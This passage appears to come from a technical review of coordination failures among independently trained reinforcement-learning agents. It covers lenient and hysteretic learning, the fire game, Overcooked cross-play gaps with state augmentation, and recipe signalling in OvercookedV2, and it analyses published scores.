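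Lenient learning makes the optimism temporary. The agent keeps a temperature T for each pair of observation and action, which falls every time the pair comes up, and ignores a negative update with probability

l = 1 − e^(−KT).

In the fire game, where K = 1 and the temperature T starts at 1, a lenient learner ignores 63% of negative updates at first and about 10% once T has fallen to 0.1. It eventually becomes an ordinary averaging learner, ideally after its partner has stopped choosing at random.

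In *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Palmer, Tuyls and colleagues (2017) applied this rule to deep networks and tested it on a grid where two agents carry goods to one of two drop zones. One zone always gives a reward of 0.8. The other gives 1 in 60% of cases and 0.4 otherwise, for an average of 0.76. They report that hysteretic learners with β = 0.7α settled on the better zone in 42.5% of 40 runs. Lenient learners did so in 75% of runs with a standard exploration method, and in every run with the best settings of another method. The agents saw the whole grid, so noisy rewards can mislead optimistic learners even without partial observability.

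In the paper on the fire game, Palmer and colleagues proposed a third method, negative update intervals, which tries to separate bad luck from miscoordination. For each type of equipment, an agent tracks the highest return it has received and a lower bound, which starts at that maximum. The bound falls gradually, but only after episodes with returns close to the maximum. The agent learns from an episode only if its return is no lower than the bound and no more than one standard deviation below the recent average for that equipment. It discards the other episodes as probable miscoordination.

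With partially stochastic rewards, an agent using this method should keep the explosive's reward of 0.8 and discard its rewards of 0 and −1. At first the agent keeps only the extinguisher's rewards of 1, so the extinguisher looks better. As it uses the extinguisher more, the bound falls, the agent starts to include the 0s in its average, and its estimate for two extinguishers drops towards 0.6. The teams in the experiment did favour extinguishers at first and then moved to explosives.

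The method depends on knowing which choices matter. The researchers specified the three types of equipment in advance, and the program gave the learner the type it had used. The method also works best when miscoordination yields a lower reward than any coordinated result. With fully stochastic rewards, an extinguisher paired with an explosive can yield 0.2, while two extinguishers can yield 0, so no reward threshold separates miscoordination from coordination.

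### How often teams found the best outcome

The researchers ran each algorithm 30 times in each layout. Runs lasted 5,000 episodes, or 10,000 for lenient learners because their temperatures took longer to fall. A run counted as reaching (A, A) if its average reward over the last 1,000 episodes was about 0.8, excluding episodes in which one agent brought an explosive and the other an extinguisher. The average therefore shows which outcome a team favoured when it coordinated, but not how often it failed to coordinate.

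| Learner | Layout 1, partner in view | Layout 2, choosing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hysteretic, β = 0.7α or 0.9α | Many runs reached (A, A) under all three reward schemes | Two runs reached it, both with β = 0.7α and noisy rewards |
| Hysteretic, β = 0.5α | Moved to (A, A) with deterministic rewards, partly towards B or C with noisy ones | Similar, but with more successes than in layout 1 under partially stochastic rewards |
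| Lenient | Moved towards (A, A) under all three | More successes than in layout 1 under deterministic and partially stochastic rewards; struggled with fully stochastic ones |
| Negative update intervals | (A, A) in most runs under all three | The same, except for a couple of runs with fully stochastic rewards |

Palmer and colleagues present most of these results as scatter plots. They give an exact count only for the less optimistic hysteretic learners in layout 2, which is 2 out of 180 runs (30 for each combination of two β values and three reward schemes).

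These learners are close to ordinary averaging, so they are the most vulnerable to relative overgeneralisation, and they gained the most from seeing their partners. Learners with a stronger remedy gained less and sometimes did worse. A visible partner and an optimistic update rule seem partly interchangeable, since both stop a partner's random choices from lowering the estimate for A. It is unclear why some optimistic learners did better in seclusion. With partially stochastic rewards, a partner who copies the first agent's choice may make (B, B) easy to reach, and optimism may then inflate its value. That would not explain why lenient learners also did better in seclusion with deterministic rewards.

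The researchers also added to layout 2 ten civilians who move randomly and block the agents' way, and trained 30 more runs per setting. The value estimates at the pickup point swung widely, and the estimate for the extinguisher often rose above the one for the explosive. Lenient learners had limited success, while teams with negative update intervals mostly returned to (A, A). With deterministic rewards, some hysteretic teams did better with civilians than without, which the researchers could not explain. The extra training may be part of the reason, since these runs had 10,000 episodes instead of 5,000.

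### What a visible choice changes

If one agent chooses first and the other watches, a simultaneous choice becomes a sequential one. The second agent no longer has to average over what its partner might do. Having seen an explosive, it can learn directly that another explosive is the best response. This in turn changes what the first agent's choices are worth. In the Climb Game, with player 1 going first:

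| Player 1's choice | Value if player 2 chooses at random | Value if player 2 responds as well as possible |
|---|---|---|
| A | −6.33 | 11 |
| B | −5.67 | 7 |
| C | 1.67 | 5 |

If the second player responds correctly with probability 1 − ε and otherwise chooses at random, the first player's expected reward is 11 − 17.33ε for A and 5 − 3.33ε for C. A is the better choice whenever ε is below 3/7, or about 0.43, so the first player can discover that A is better while its partner is still exploring a good deal.

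This works only if the second agent learns to respond, and Palmer describes a small follow-up that tests whether it does. The researchers took 20 teams with fixed policies from a simplified layout 1, in which one agent often waited to see what the other would take. They sorted the teams by whether they usually chose explosives or extinguishers, then paired the leaders of one kind with the followers of the other. Half the followers switched to match their new leader. Palmer did not know why only some agents learned to adapt. A likely reason is that once a leader has settled on one item, its follower gets no further reward for paying attention, as in the two-door game.

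The follow-up comes closest to a test with unfamiliar partners. The main experiment only measures which outcome a team learns, and a team that reaches (A, A) may contain two agents that would take the explosive whatever their partner did. If every training run ended at (A, A), such agents would still choose compatible equipment when paired across runs. If half the runs ended at (A, A) and half at (B, B), and no agent adapted, the self-play score under deterministic rewards would be 0.7. With many runs, the cross-play score would be about −0.15, because half of the pairs would choose incompatible equipment and earn −1. A better learning method could close this gap of 0.85 by bringing every run to (A, A), without making any agent more adaptable.

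The layouts also differ in more than whether agents can see their partner's choice. The main area where the fire breaks out is the same size in both, with 90 cells the agents can occupy and 25 possible fire locations. But the agents start in different places, the full grids differ in size, and the restricted window in layout 2 may also make the fire harder to find. A longer walk to the fire would shrink the difference in value between the rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95, the difference between rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, discounted to the pickup point, is 0.24 if the fire is 10 steps away and 0.09 if it is 30 steps away, so the same noise could more easily reverse their order. A cleaner test would keep layout 1 and hide only the partner's colour during the pickup.

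### Remedies since 2019

Many newer methods train agents centrally, with one value function for the team that splits into a part for each agent. Palmer noted in 2020 that these factored value functions can suffer from relative overgeneralisation, as independent learners can. Other researchers have since applied the older remedies in new settings. *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models* (2023), for example, builds hysteretic and lenient rules into models of human decision-making.

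Both rules are still standard. The 2025 survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* describes hysteretic Q-learning as a foundational method and recommends it for cooperative tasks with partial observability. Amato's 2026 introduction also covers lenient Q-learning, in a form that assigns values to whole histories instead of states.

Lenient agents already learn slowly when they have many different observations, and using histories makes this worse. In a simplified layout 1 with a single fire, Palmer varied the number of cells from which the agents could reach it, with 20 runs per setting. Lenient teams moved to (A, A) much more slowly when there were more such cells, because each observation-action pair had its own temperature to bring down. An agent with memory has far more histories than observations and meets each one less often, so unless it groups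 similar histories, it could remain too optimistic about most of them for a very long time.

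## Overcooked with a full view: failures caused by unfamiliar situations

Agents in Laser Tag and in the second layout of the fire game see only part of their map, so hidden information may be one cause of their failures. In the original research version of the cooking game Overcooked, both agents see everything, but agents from different training runs still fail together in some kitchens. Hidden parts of the map cannot explain these failures.

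### The kitchen and its five layouts

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, simplified the commercial video game Overcooked to study how learning agents work with people. Two cooks share a small gridworld kitchen. They put three onions into a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving area. Each soup earns the team 20 points. A cook can move in four directions, wait, or interact with the object in front of it. Cooks can also leave things on empty counters for each other.

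At every step, each agent receives a stack of 20 grids the size of the kitchen. Together, the grids show the full current state, including the agents' positions and directions, the dispensers and the objects on the counters. There is only one recipe, so neither agent has private information about the order.

The game has five standard layouts:

- Cramped Room is a small shared space with one pot, where the cooks easily get in each other's way.
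- Asymmetric Advantages puts the cooks in separate areas. One is closer to the onions and the other to the serving area, so they do best by specialising.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop. Efficient play there usually takes both pots and compatible directions of movement, according to *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026).
- Forced Coordination divides the kitchen so that neither cook can serve a soup alone. They have to pass things over a counter.
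- Counter Circuit is a larger loop around a long counter. A good team hands onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it.

Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents scored very well with their own partners and much worse with a model that imitated human players. In Coordination Ring, the agents relied on traffic moving in one direction, clockwise or counterclockwise, in a given part of the task, and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot, so an agent would wait for a soup from that pot while its human partner was filling the other one.

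### What a full view leaves unknown

An agent that sees the whole state can, in principle, work out every optimal joint policy from that state and play its part in one of them. Gessler and colleagues point out that two such agents fail only if they pick joint policies that clash immediately.

However, *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) describes the partner's policy as a hidden part of the state, which an agent can infer only from the partner's past actions. The agents that Gessler and colleagues trained in these kitchens had no memory, so they could react to a partner's current position but not to its earlier actions.

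Gessler and colleagues see three possible causes of a cross-play gap when agents can see the full state. The agents may have learned the task badly, they may follow incompatible conventions, or their policies may be brittle and work only in situations the agents have practised. Whether a failure comes from conventions or brittleness depends on which facts about a partner matter. *Who Needs to Know?* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a driver, who has to know which side of the road others use but can ignore exactly how they accelerate. If a driver crashes because another car accelerated a little faster than usual, the cause is a lack of practice rather than a missing convention.

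Overcooked has both kinds of difference. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, describe two teams that divide the work the same way and differ only in the routes they walk. Members of the two teams should be able to swap partners without doing worse. But an agent that has only received onions from the right may not react properly when a new partner brings them from the left.

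### The same loss without a convention

The Button Game isolates brittleness by having Bob tell from a light bulb which pet Alice saw. There are N buttons and 2N bulbs, both sets numbered from 0. Button a lights bulb 2a + b, where b is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog.

Suppose there are ten buttons and one Alice has settled on button 2 for cats and button 4 for dogs. The Bob trained with it then sees only bulbs 4 and 9, and learns to answer "cat" and "dog". An Alice from another run may press button 7 for both animals, which lights bulb 14 or 15. If Bob keeps a separate estimate for each bulb, its experience with bulbs 4 and 9 doesn't help with the other 18. Unless Bob learned about them early in training, its guess is random and earns 10 or −10 points, which averages to 0.

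If every Alice settles on its buttons at random, a new Alice presses the familiar button one time in N. The self-play score is 10 and the cross-play score is 10/N. The proportional loss is therefore 1 − 1/N, or 0.9 with ten buttons, the same as in the game with ten identical levers.

The two games would produce similar cross-play matrices, but they pose different problems. No choice of lever works with every partner, whereas a Bob that knows all the bulbs is right with every Alice. A large cross-play gap therefore does not by itself show that agents lack a shared convention.

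### Practising from other teams' situations

To find out which problem the kitchens pose, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents on each layout with PPO in ordinary self-play, using one network for both cooks. They then trained another ten with state augmentation, which changes where the episodes begin:

1. Pair the current policies with one another and let each pair play a number of episodes.
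2. Store every tenth state from these episodes in a buffer.
3. Train each policy in self-play, but start every episode from a state drawn at random from the buffer.
4. Empty the buffer and start again with the updated policies, for ten rounds in all.

Both groups trained for the same total number of steps. An agent in the augmented group might begin an episode face to face with its partner in a narrow corridor, because two mismatched cooks had got stuck there. It then had to continue from that position with a copy of itself. Sarkar and colleagues had earlier used a similar method, called mixed-play, to discourage agents from sabotaging partners they recognised as strangers. Their episodes began with a mixture of self-play and cross-play moves, then switched to self-play without warning.

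Gessler and colleagues then tested every pairing within each group for 500 episodes:

| Layout | Standard self-play | Standard cross-play | Gap | Augmented self-play | Augmented cross-play | Gap | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 | – |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 | – |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 | 40% |
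| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 | 87% |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 | 58% |

(The gap of 8 in Forced Coordination differs from 200 − 193 because of rounding.)

In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, ordinary self-play was enough. Gessler and colleagues suggest that these kitchens have few high-scoring strategies, so a new partner rarely does anything unexpected. Another possible reason is that the cooks depend little on each other, as in the apple-collecting game Gathering. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) reports consistently low interdependence between leading Overcooked agents and their human partners, although earlier work had taken the agents' high scores as a sign of cooperation. A gap of zero is therefore weak evidence that agents can coordinate.

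In the other three kitchens, the standard averages combine very uneven results. In Forced Coordination, some pairs of agents trained separately scored as well as agents trained together, while others delivered less than one soup per episode. With state augmentation, no pairing in any kitchen failed completely.

### How much of the gap state coverage explains

Gessler and colleagues attribute most of the cross-play gap to poor state coverage and conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing coordination with new partners. The results for Forced Coordination fit this explanation well, but the method left 60% of the gap in Coordination Ring and 42% in Counter Circuit.

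The remaining gaps are partly due to better self-play. In Coordination Ring, augmented agents scored 198 with strangers, close to the 214 that standard agents scored with their own partners. But their self-play score also rose, to 269, because some agents discovered strategies worth about 300 points. Had it stayed at 214, the gap would have shrunk to 16. The same calculation for Counter Circuit gives a gap of 23 instead of 44. The proportional loss fell from 0.55 to 0.26 in Coordination Ring and from 0.64 to 0.24 in Counter Circuit.

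It would still be wrong to dismiss the remaining gap as a side effect of success, because wider practice may have led some runs to a new convention, a 300-point strategy that works only if both cooks know it. The scores do not show whether this happened. The agents' lack of memory is another possible cause, because a cook that cannot remember which way its partner has been walking has less information to act on when they meet.

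Another problem is that the stored states came from games among the same ten policies that later met in the test, so each agent practised from positions its future partners had helped to create. Gessler and colleagues reply that they never trained two different policies together, which they think prevents the agents from forming shared conventions during training. This did rule out the most direct way to form a shared convention, because no agent ever received a reward for its response to another run's policy.

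The buffer still links the ten runs indirectly. If seven policies in Coordination Ring went clockwise, most of the stored states would have cooks and onions placed for clockwise traffic, and the other three policies would get extra practice at it. All ten could then drift towards the same direction, which would raise the cross-play score without making any agent more flexible. There is no evidence that this happened, but the experiment cannot rule it out because Gessler and colleagues tested pairings only within each group. A cleaner test would use ten new partners whose games supplied none of the stored states.

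Knott and colleagues came closer to such a test in 2021, using starting states from games between people. They wrote small tests with obvious right answers, such as picking up a finished soup that someone has left on a counter, or taking over when the partner stops moving. None of their learning agents passed more than 65% of the tests overall, while a hand-designed planning agent passed 86% of the tests with unusual states. Starting training episodes from states in human games improved the learning agents' results on these tests, but their average reward with 20 unfamiliar models of human players stayed the same or fell.

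These agents trained with models of people rather than in self-play, so the result does not contradict that of Gessler and colleagues. But it means that practice in unusual situations can make an agent more robust without raising its average score with new partners.

### Training on many kitchens

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues considered whether their agents just needed experience of more states. They thought this unlikely, because their planning agents could handle any state and still did badly with the human model. But they did suggest training a single agent on arbitrary layouts, which might force it to learn more general ways of working together.

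Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. They trained agents in self-play for 3 billion steps on randomly generated kitchens that did not include the five standard layouts. When paired with partners from other runs, these agents still scored higher on average across the five layouts than agents trained on those layouts. Each agent had only played with itself, so the improvement must have come from the variety of kitchens. This supports the explanation based on state coverage.

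Jha and colleagues' runs might all have learned the same habit, such as always going clockwise. To rule this out, they also paired agents trained by different methods, and their own agents did well in those pairings too.

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the same method and got weaker results. Training on many kitchens raised the cross-play score from 41 to 175 in Coordination Ring and from 10 to 81 in Forced Coordination, but only from 32 to 52 in Counter Circuit. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores in Counter Circuit fell from 126 to 30, mainly because the self-play score dropped from 158 to 82.

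The strongest evidence against a pure coverage explanation comes from Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained several agents on many kitchens and compared what each did in the same situation. In Coordination Ring, a cook stands in the bottom left corner, facing up and holding an onion. Some agents start clockwise by going up, while others start counterclockwise by going right. Training on many kitchens had not removed the habit that Carroll and colleagues noticed in 2019.

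Zhang and colleagues also used a foraging game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. The game resembles the two-door game, except that each agent can see where the other is going. Agents trained with many goal positions had no trouble with new positions, but their scores dropped when they played with a new partner, so unfamiliar goal positions cannot explain the drop.

Jha and colleagues had done better in a similar game, where two agents must go to different goals. After training with random positions, their agents reached a normalised score of 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a layout they had never seen, compared with 0.955 for a player that responds perfectly. It is unclear why varied positions were enough in one game and not in the other.

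### Unfamiliar states and unfamiliar partners

State augmentation changes where an episode starts, but the partner is still a copy of the agent, so it may leave out situations that arise only when a partner keeps behaving differently. *PopGen* (2026) gives an example from a version of Overcooked in which a cook has to start the pot. The self-play agent had learned to collect dishes and serve. With a partner that filled the pot but never started it, the agent picked up a dish about 22 times per episode and served nothing. With partners that only fetched dishes and served, it did almost nothing and never put an onion in the pot. An agent trained with varied partners brought those same partners about five onions per episode.

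The self-play agent has seen full and empty pots, but it has not played with a partner that leaves them that way. State coverage in the narrow sense of the positions of cooks and objects therefore provides only part of the experience an agent needs.

The amount that agents lose also varies greatly between experiments. Kang and colleagues trained ten agents per layout with independent PPO, as Gessler and colleagues did, but for 30 million steps instead of 10 million:

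| Layout | Gessler and colleagues: self-play / cross-play | Proportional loss | Kang and colleagues: self-play / cross-play | Proportional loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 0.01 | 253 / 187 | 0.26 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 0.55 | 287 / 41 | 0.86 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 0.31 | 200 / 10 | 0.95 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 0.64 | 158 / 32 | 0.80 |

In Forced Coordination, two groups of agents had almost identical self-play scores, but one group's score fell by 31% with unfamiliar partners and the other's by 95%. Longer training may have made the agents more specialised, but the experiments probably differ in other ways too. Since the loss depends on more than the kitchen layout, an experiment on hidden information needs its own full-view baseline, trained with the same method. The difference between two laboratories' baselines can be larger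 than the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

Kang and colleagues also built Multi-Destination Spread, a game with a much larger drop in score. Four agents start in the centre of a fully visible five-by-five grid and have to reach four different destinations. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own partners and 77 with unfamiliar ones. There are 24 ways to assign the destinations, so separately trained teams are likely to learn different assignments.

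Disagreement alone does not explain why the mixed teams earned only 8% of the maximum reward. Kang and colleagues describe the reward as proportional to the number of agents that reach different destinations. Four agents choosing destinations at random would cover 2.7 of them on average, so they should earn about 68% of the maximum. Either the reward for partial success is smaller than the description suggests, or many agents got stuck on the way because they had never met a partner heading for the same place.

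When Kang and colleagues trained agents with partners that took a variety of routes, their score with strangers rose to 957. The game still had 24 possible assignments, but the agents could see where the others were going and adjust. With a full view, an agent with the right experience can often make up for a missing convention by watching its partner. Practice can't make this possible in the second layout of the fire game, because each agent must choose its equipment before it can see what the other has taken.

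## OvercookedV2: failures caused by information only one agent has

In the original Overcooked kitchens, neither cook has information that the other lacks. Gessler and colleagues therefore built a successor, OvercookedV2, in which one cook often knows what to make and the other doesn't. Agents that train together do well in the new kitchens, but agents paired from different training runs often finish with a negative score, which is worse than if they had done nothing.

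### What changed in the kitchen

The first change limits each agent's view to the cells within a set radius. The experiments on the new layouts used a radius of 2, which gives a window of 25 cells.

The second is a choice of recipes. A recipe consists of three ingredients, and a block called the recipe indicator shows which one to cook. An agent can read the indicator only when it is in view, and in some layouts one agent can never get close enough to see it. The recipe is then asymmetric information, because one agent has it and its partner needs it.

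The third change is randomness. The game draws a random recipe at the start of each episode and can draw a new one after each successful delivery. The cooks can also start in random cells, facing random directions. A team can therefore no longer succeed by repeating a memorised list of actions. With two recipes and eight deliveries, for example, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences of orders.

Gessler and colleagues argue that a smaller view radius alone would not make partial observability matter. In an original kitchen with a limited view, a cook may lose sight of a pot, but it can walk over and look, and it always knows which soup to make. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* that a single fixed recipe makes uncertainty about a partner purely spatial. Gessler and colleagues also trained agents on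 the five original layouts with a radius of 2 and random starting positions. These agents scored at least as well as earlier agents with a full view. The researchers attribute this to the small kitchens and the fact that the cooks usually share a room.

That result is for agents playing with their own partners, so it doesn't settle whether a smaller radius hurts new pairings. There is also some evidence that a limited view creates private information by itself. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, found that one agent's private information helped predict its teammate's actions in nine of 11 OvercookedV2 scenarios, compared with one of the five original layouts. Five of the 11 scenarios are OvercookedV2 versions of those original layouts, so at least three of them are among the nine. But the cook can usually recover this kind of information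 by moving, which it can't do for a recipe displayed in a room it cannot enter.

### Three ways to pass on a recipe

Gessler and colleagues designed three families of layouts, each with a simple version and a more complex one. Every layout has two possible recipes, here called onion soup and broccoli soup, each made of three units of a single ingredient. The team gains 20 points for a correct delivery and loses 20 for a wrong one.

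The penalty is meant to stop the cook from ignoring its partner and delivering the two soups in turn. Gessler and colleagues write that this strategy would earn zero on average. Under the rules they describe, it would do slightly better, because a new recipe comes up only after a successful delivery, so after a wrong delivery the other soup is certain to be right. Two thirds of the cook's deliveries would then be correct, for an average of 6.7 points each, or about 53 points over eight deliveries.

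In the Grounded Coordination layouts, one agent can see the recipe and the other has to cook. The informed agent can signal with its movements or by putting ingredients on a counter where the cook will see them, but these signals have no built-in meaning. It can also press a button that displays the recipe for a while, which reduces the team's reward. Gessler and colleagues call the button a grounded channel because the information it displays is reliable whatever the sender intends.

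Agents that train together have no reason to keep using the button if they can learn an unpenalized signal. Suppose each order takes one button press, which deducts c points, where c is between 0 and 20. If the cook understands the unpenalized signal, the team earns 20 points per delivery with the signal and 20 − c with the button. With a new partner that is as likely to misread the signal as to understand it, the team averages 0 points with the signal and still earns 20 − c with the button. Self-play therefore favors the signal, although new partners would do better with the button.

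The Test-Time Protocol Formation layouts have no button. Instead, the agents receive a signal when a delivery is successful, which allows two unfamiliar agents to work out a code as they play. The informed agent might put an onion on the counter, and the cook guesses what it means. If no success signal follows, the cook can switch to the other reading and keep to it. An ideal pair that makes eight deliveries earns 160 points if the first guess is right and 120 if it is wrong. Each happens half the time, so the pair averages 140 points, only 20 fewer than a pair that already shares a code. But the agents must change how they read a signal during an episode, and they get no practice at this in self-play because their partners already use the same code.

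The Demo Cook layouts have neither a button nor feedback, so the uninformed agent has to work out the recipe from what its partner cooks. This is easier to interpret than an ingredient on a counter, because a partner that put the wrong ingredient in the pot as a signal would spoil the dish. An onion, for example, rules out a pure broccoli soup from that pot. It therefore makes sense for the partner to show the recipe by starting to make it.

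### The same onion, two meanings

Gessler and colleagues watched recordings of the games and saw self-play agents put an ingredient on the middle counter as a signal. New partners responded by stalling completely or repeatedly delivering the wrong soup.

The second failure can happen as follows. Suppose that in team 1, an onion on the counter means onion soup, while team 2 happened to learn the reverse code, in which an onion means broccoli soup. Both codes earn a full score within their own teams, just as both doors do in the two-door game. The informed agent from team 1 is then paired with the cook from team 2.

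1. The indicator shows onion soup. The informed agent puts an onion on the middle counter.
2. The cook comes within two cells of the counter, sees the onion and makes broccoli soup.
3. The cook delivers the soup and the team loses 20 points.
4. Because the delivery was wrong, the recipe stays the same. The onion is still on the counter, and the cook starts another broccoli soup.

After eight deliveries the pair has −160 points, whereas each agent would have earned 160 with its own partner. The cook saw an onion on this counter many times in training, so its reaction is well practised. More training on such states with its own partner would only reinforce how it interprets the onion. The cook also cannot detect the mistake, because it never sees the recipe and this layout has no delivery signal.

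This makes a signalling convention harder to repair than the traffic conventions of the original game. In the original game, a cook can see the whole kitchen, so it can notice its partner coming the other way round the counter and give way. In the new kitchens, a cook can't see the information it would need to correct itself, because that is the information its partner is trying to send.

Stalling can have a different cause. If a third team's informed agent signals by where it stands, the cook from team 2 may wait all episode for something to appear on the counter, because it has no rule for a partner that never puts anything there. That pair would score about 0. Total scores therefore help to separate the two failures, because a strongly negative score requires many wrong deliveries.

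### Scores with new partners

As in the original kitchens, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents per layout in ordinary self-play and ten with state augmentation. State augmentation starts training episodes from situations recorded in games between different runs. The table gives means and standard deviations, and the proportional loss is calculated from the two means.

| Layout | Training | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Published gap | Proportional loss |
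|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | Standard | 154 ± 10 | −55 ± 124 | 210 ± 51 | 1.36 |
| | Augmented | 156 ± 29 | −17 ± 115 | 176 ± 69 | 1.11 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | Standard | 164 ± 10 | −12 ± 75 | 175 ± 28 | 1.07 |
| | Augmented | 165 ± 7 | −16 ± 65 | 183 ± 26 | 1.10 |
| Test-Time Simple | Standard | 145 ± 22 | −81 ± 99 | 220 ± 26 | 1.56 |
| | Augmented | 161 ± 18 | −55 ± 103 | 230 ± 53 | 1.34 |
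| Test-Time Wide | Standard | 194 ± 12 | −30 ± 96 | 220 ± 31 | 1.15 |
| | Augmented | 137 ± 82 | −12 ± 72 | 142 ± 81 | 1.09 |
| Demo Cook Simple | Standard | 172 ± 19 | 36 ± 82 | 138 ± 48 | 0.79 |
| | Augmented | 170 ± 16 | 112 ± 50 | 54 ± 36 | 0.34 |
| Demo Cook Wide | Standard | about 180 | 40 ± 61 | 140 ± 13 | about 0.78 |
| | Augmented | 192 ± 7 | 60 ± 60 | 138 ± 23 | 0.69 |

(The first self-play score for Demo Cook Wide is an estimate, obtained by adding the gap to the cross-play score. The published gaps differ from the difference between the means by up to 14 points, probably because of a different way of averaging.)

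With standard training, agents paired with new partners (cross-play) scored below zero on average in all four layouts where the informed agent has to rely on a button or an arbitrary signal. Cross-play scores also vary far more than scores with the agents' own partners (self-play). In Grounded Coordination Simple, the standard deviation is 124 points in cross-play and 10 in self-play, so some unfamiliar pairs evidently did well while others lost heavily.

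Two opposite codes would produce such a spread. If a matching pair earns 154 points and a mismatched pair loses 154, ten runs that split evenly between the codes average −17 in cross-play. The average is negative because only four of each run's nine partners share its code. An 8–2 split would give 44, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance about one time in nine, so the average over ten runs is a rough measure.

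If right and wrong deliveries are equally frequent, no split of ten runs between two opposite codes would produce a score as low as −55. The rule for changing recipes could account for the rest of the shortfall. A cook that cannot read its partner's signals and always makes onion soup succeeds until the order changes to broccoli. After that, every delivery is wrong and the order never changes again. In eight deliveries, such a cook is right about once and loses 120 points in total, a much worse result than guessing at random would give.

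### Where practice helps

State augmentation removed 61% of the gap in Demo Cook Simple, where the cross-play score rose from 36 to 112. In Grounded Coordination Simple it removed only 16%, and new pairings still averaged −17. The 38-point improvement there is small enough that it could have come from a different split between codes.

The likely reason is the difference between the two kinds of signal. In Demo Cook Simple, an agent can learn from its own partner that onions in the pot mean onion soup, and this remains true with any sensible partner. It may lack practice in recognising this when a new partner uses another pot or arrives later than expected. Bob had the same problem in the Button Game, and experience of more situations can solve it. In Grounded Coordination Simple, however, an agent cannot learn which code a new partner uses by practising with a copy of itself.

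The other layouts fit this explanation less well. Demo Cook Wide is supposed to pose the same kind of problem as Demo Cook Simple, but augmentation only reduced its gap from 140 to 138. The larger kitchen may offer more arbitrary ways to signal, or the stored states may have covered too few of its situations. In Test-Time Wide the gap fell by 78 points, but mostly because the self-play score dropped by 57. The new self-play score has a standard deviation of 82, which suggests that some augmented teams never learned the task well.

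Gessler and colleagues conclude that exhaustive state coverage is not enough to coordinate well in these layouts, but their experiment shows only that this form of state augmentation is not enough. In the original kitchens, the current state contained everything the memoryless agents could use. Agents in OvercookedV2 act on their whole history of observations, and their memory starts empty in every episode. If an episode begins from a stored state with an onion on the counter, the agents have no memory of who put it there or what the recipe was at the time. The augmented agents therefore practised from unfamiliar states without the histories that led to them, so some of the remaining gap may still come from a lack of experience, particularly in Demo Cook Wide.

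A newer experiment shows that the way the program encodes an agent's view also affects how well it plays with new partners. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) trained 12 plain self-play teams on Demo Cook Simple. These agents scored 167.6 with their own partners and 104.2 with new ones, compared with 172 and 36 in 2025. The original program placed each agent's small window inside an otherwise blank map of the whole kitchen, while Benintendi and colleagues gave their agents only the window, centred on the agent. When they used the original encoding with one of their other training methods, the agents developed additional conventions tied to fixed positions in the kitchen.

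The original encoding included an agent's exact position. Without this information, the self-play score was almost the same and the cross-play score was nearly three times as high. The two experiments also differed in their networks and in how pairings were chosen, so the encoding may not explain the whole difference. Still, agents with less information may coordinate better with new partners in this case, because they have fewer arbitrary details on which to build a convention.

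Benintendi and colleagues also measured how little the two cooks' views overlap. In games between agents trained with their own method, the views overlapped for 262 of 400 steps, and the shared area averaged 11 cells. Even when their views overlap, the cooks may not see each other, because with a radius of 2 the views can overlap at up to four cells apart, but each cook sees its partner only within two. This may be one reason self-play agents signal with objects, since an onion left on the counter stays there until the partner comes past.

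### Losses of more than 100%

The proportional loss is a poor guide to these results because penalties can push it above 100%, as in Boutilier's example. This happens in eight of the 12 rows.

Suppose a trained team makes eight correct deliveries, while a new pairing makes four correct and four wrong ones. With the penalty for wrong deliveries, the trained team scores 160 and the new pairing scores 0, a loss of 100%. Without the penalty, the new pairing scores 80, a loss of 50%. A pair that delivers nothing loses 100% under either rule, so with the penalty its ratio is the same as that of a pair that is right half the time.

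In Test-Time Wide, state augmentation also lowered the ratio only from 1.15 to 1.09, even though the gap shrank by more than a third and the self-play score fell by more than a quarter. Looking at both scores directly is therefore better than relying on the ratio. Separate counts of correct and wrong deliveries would be better still, because they would show whether agents misread each other or stopped working.

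### What the comparison with the original game cannot show

The largest gap for standard self-play agents was 118 points in the original kitchens and 220 in the new ones. It is tempting to attribute the increase to hidden information, but the two sets of experiments by Gessler and colleagues differ in many ways:

| | Original kitchens | New layouts |
|---|---|---|
| View | Whole kitchen | Radius of 2 |
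| Recipes | One, known to both cooks | Two, with the current one often visible to only one cook |
| Wrong delivery | No penalty | −20 points |
| Starting positions | Fixed in standard training | Random |
| Kitchens | Five standard layouts | Six layouts designed to make coordination difficult |
| Network | No memory | Memory and three extra layers to process the observations |
| Training steps | 10 million | 30 million in standard self-play |

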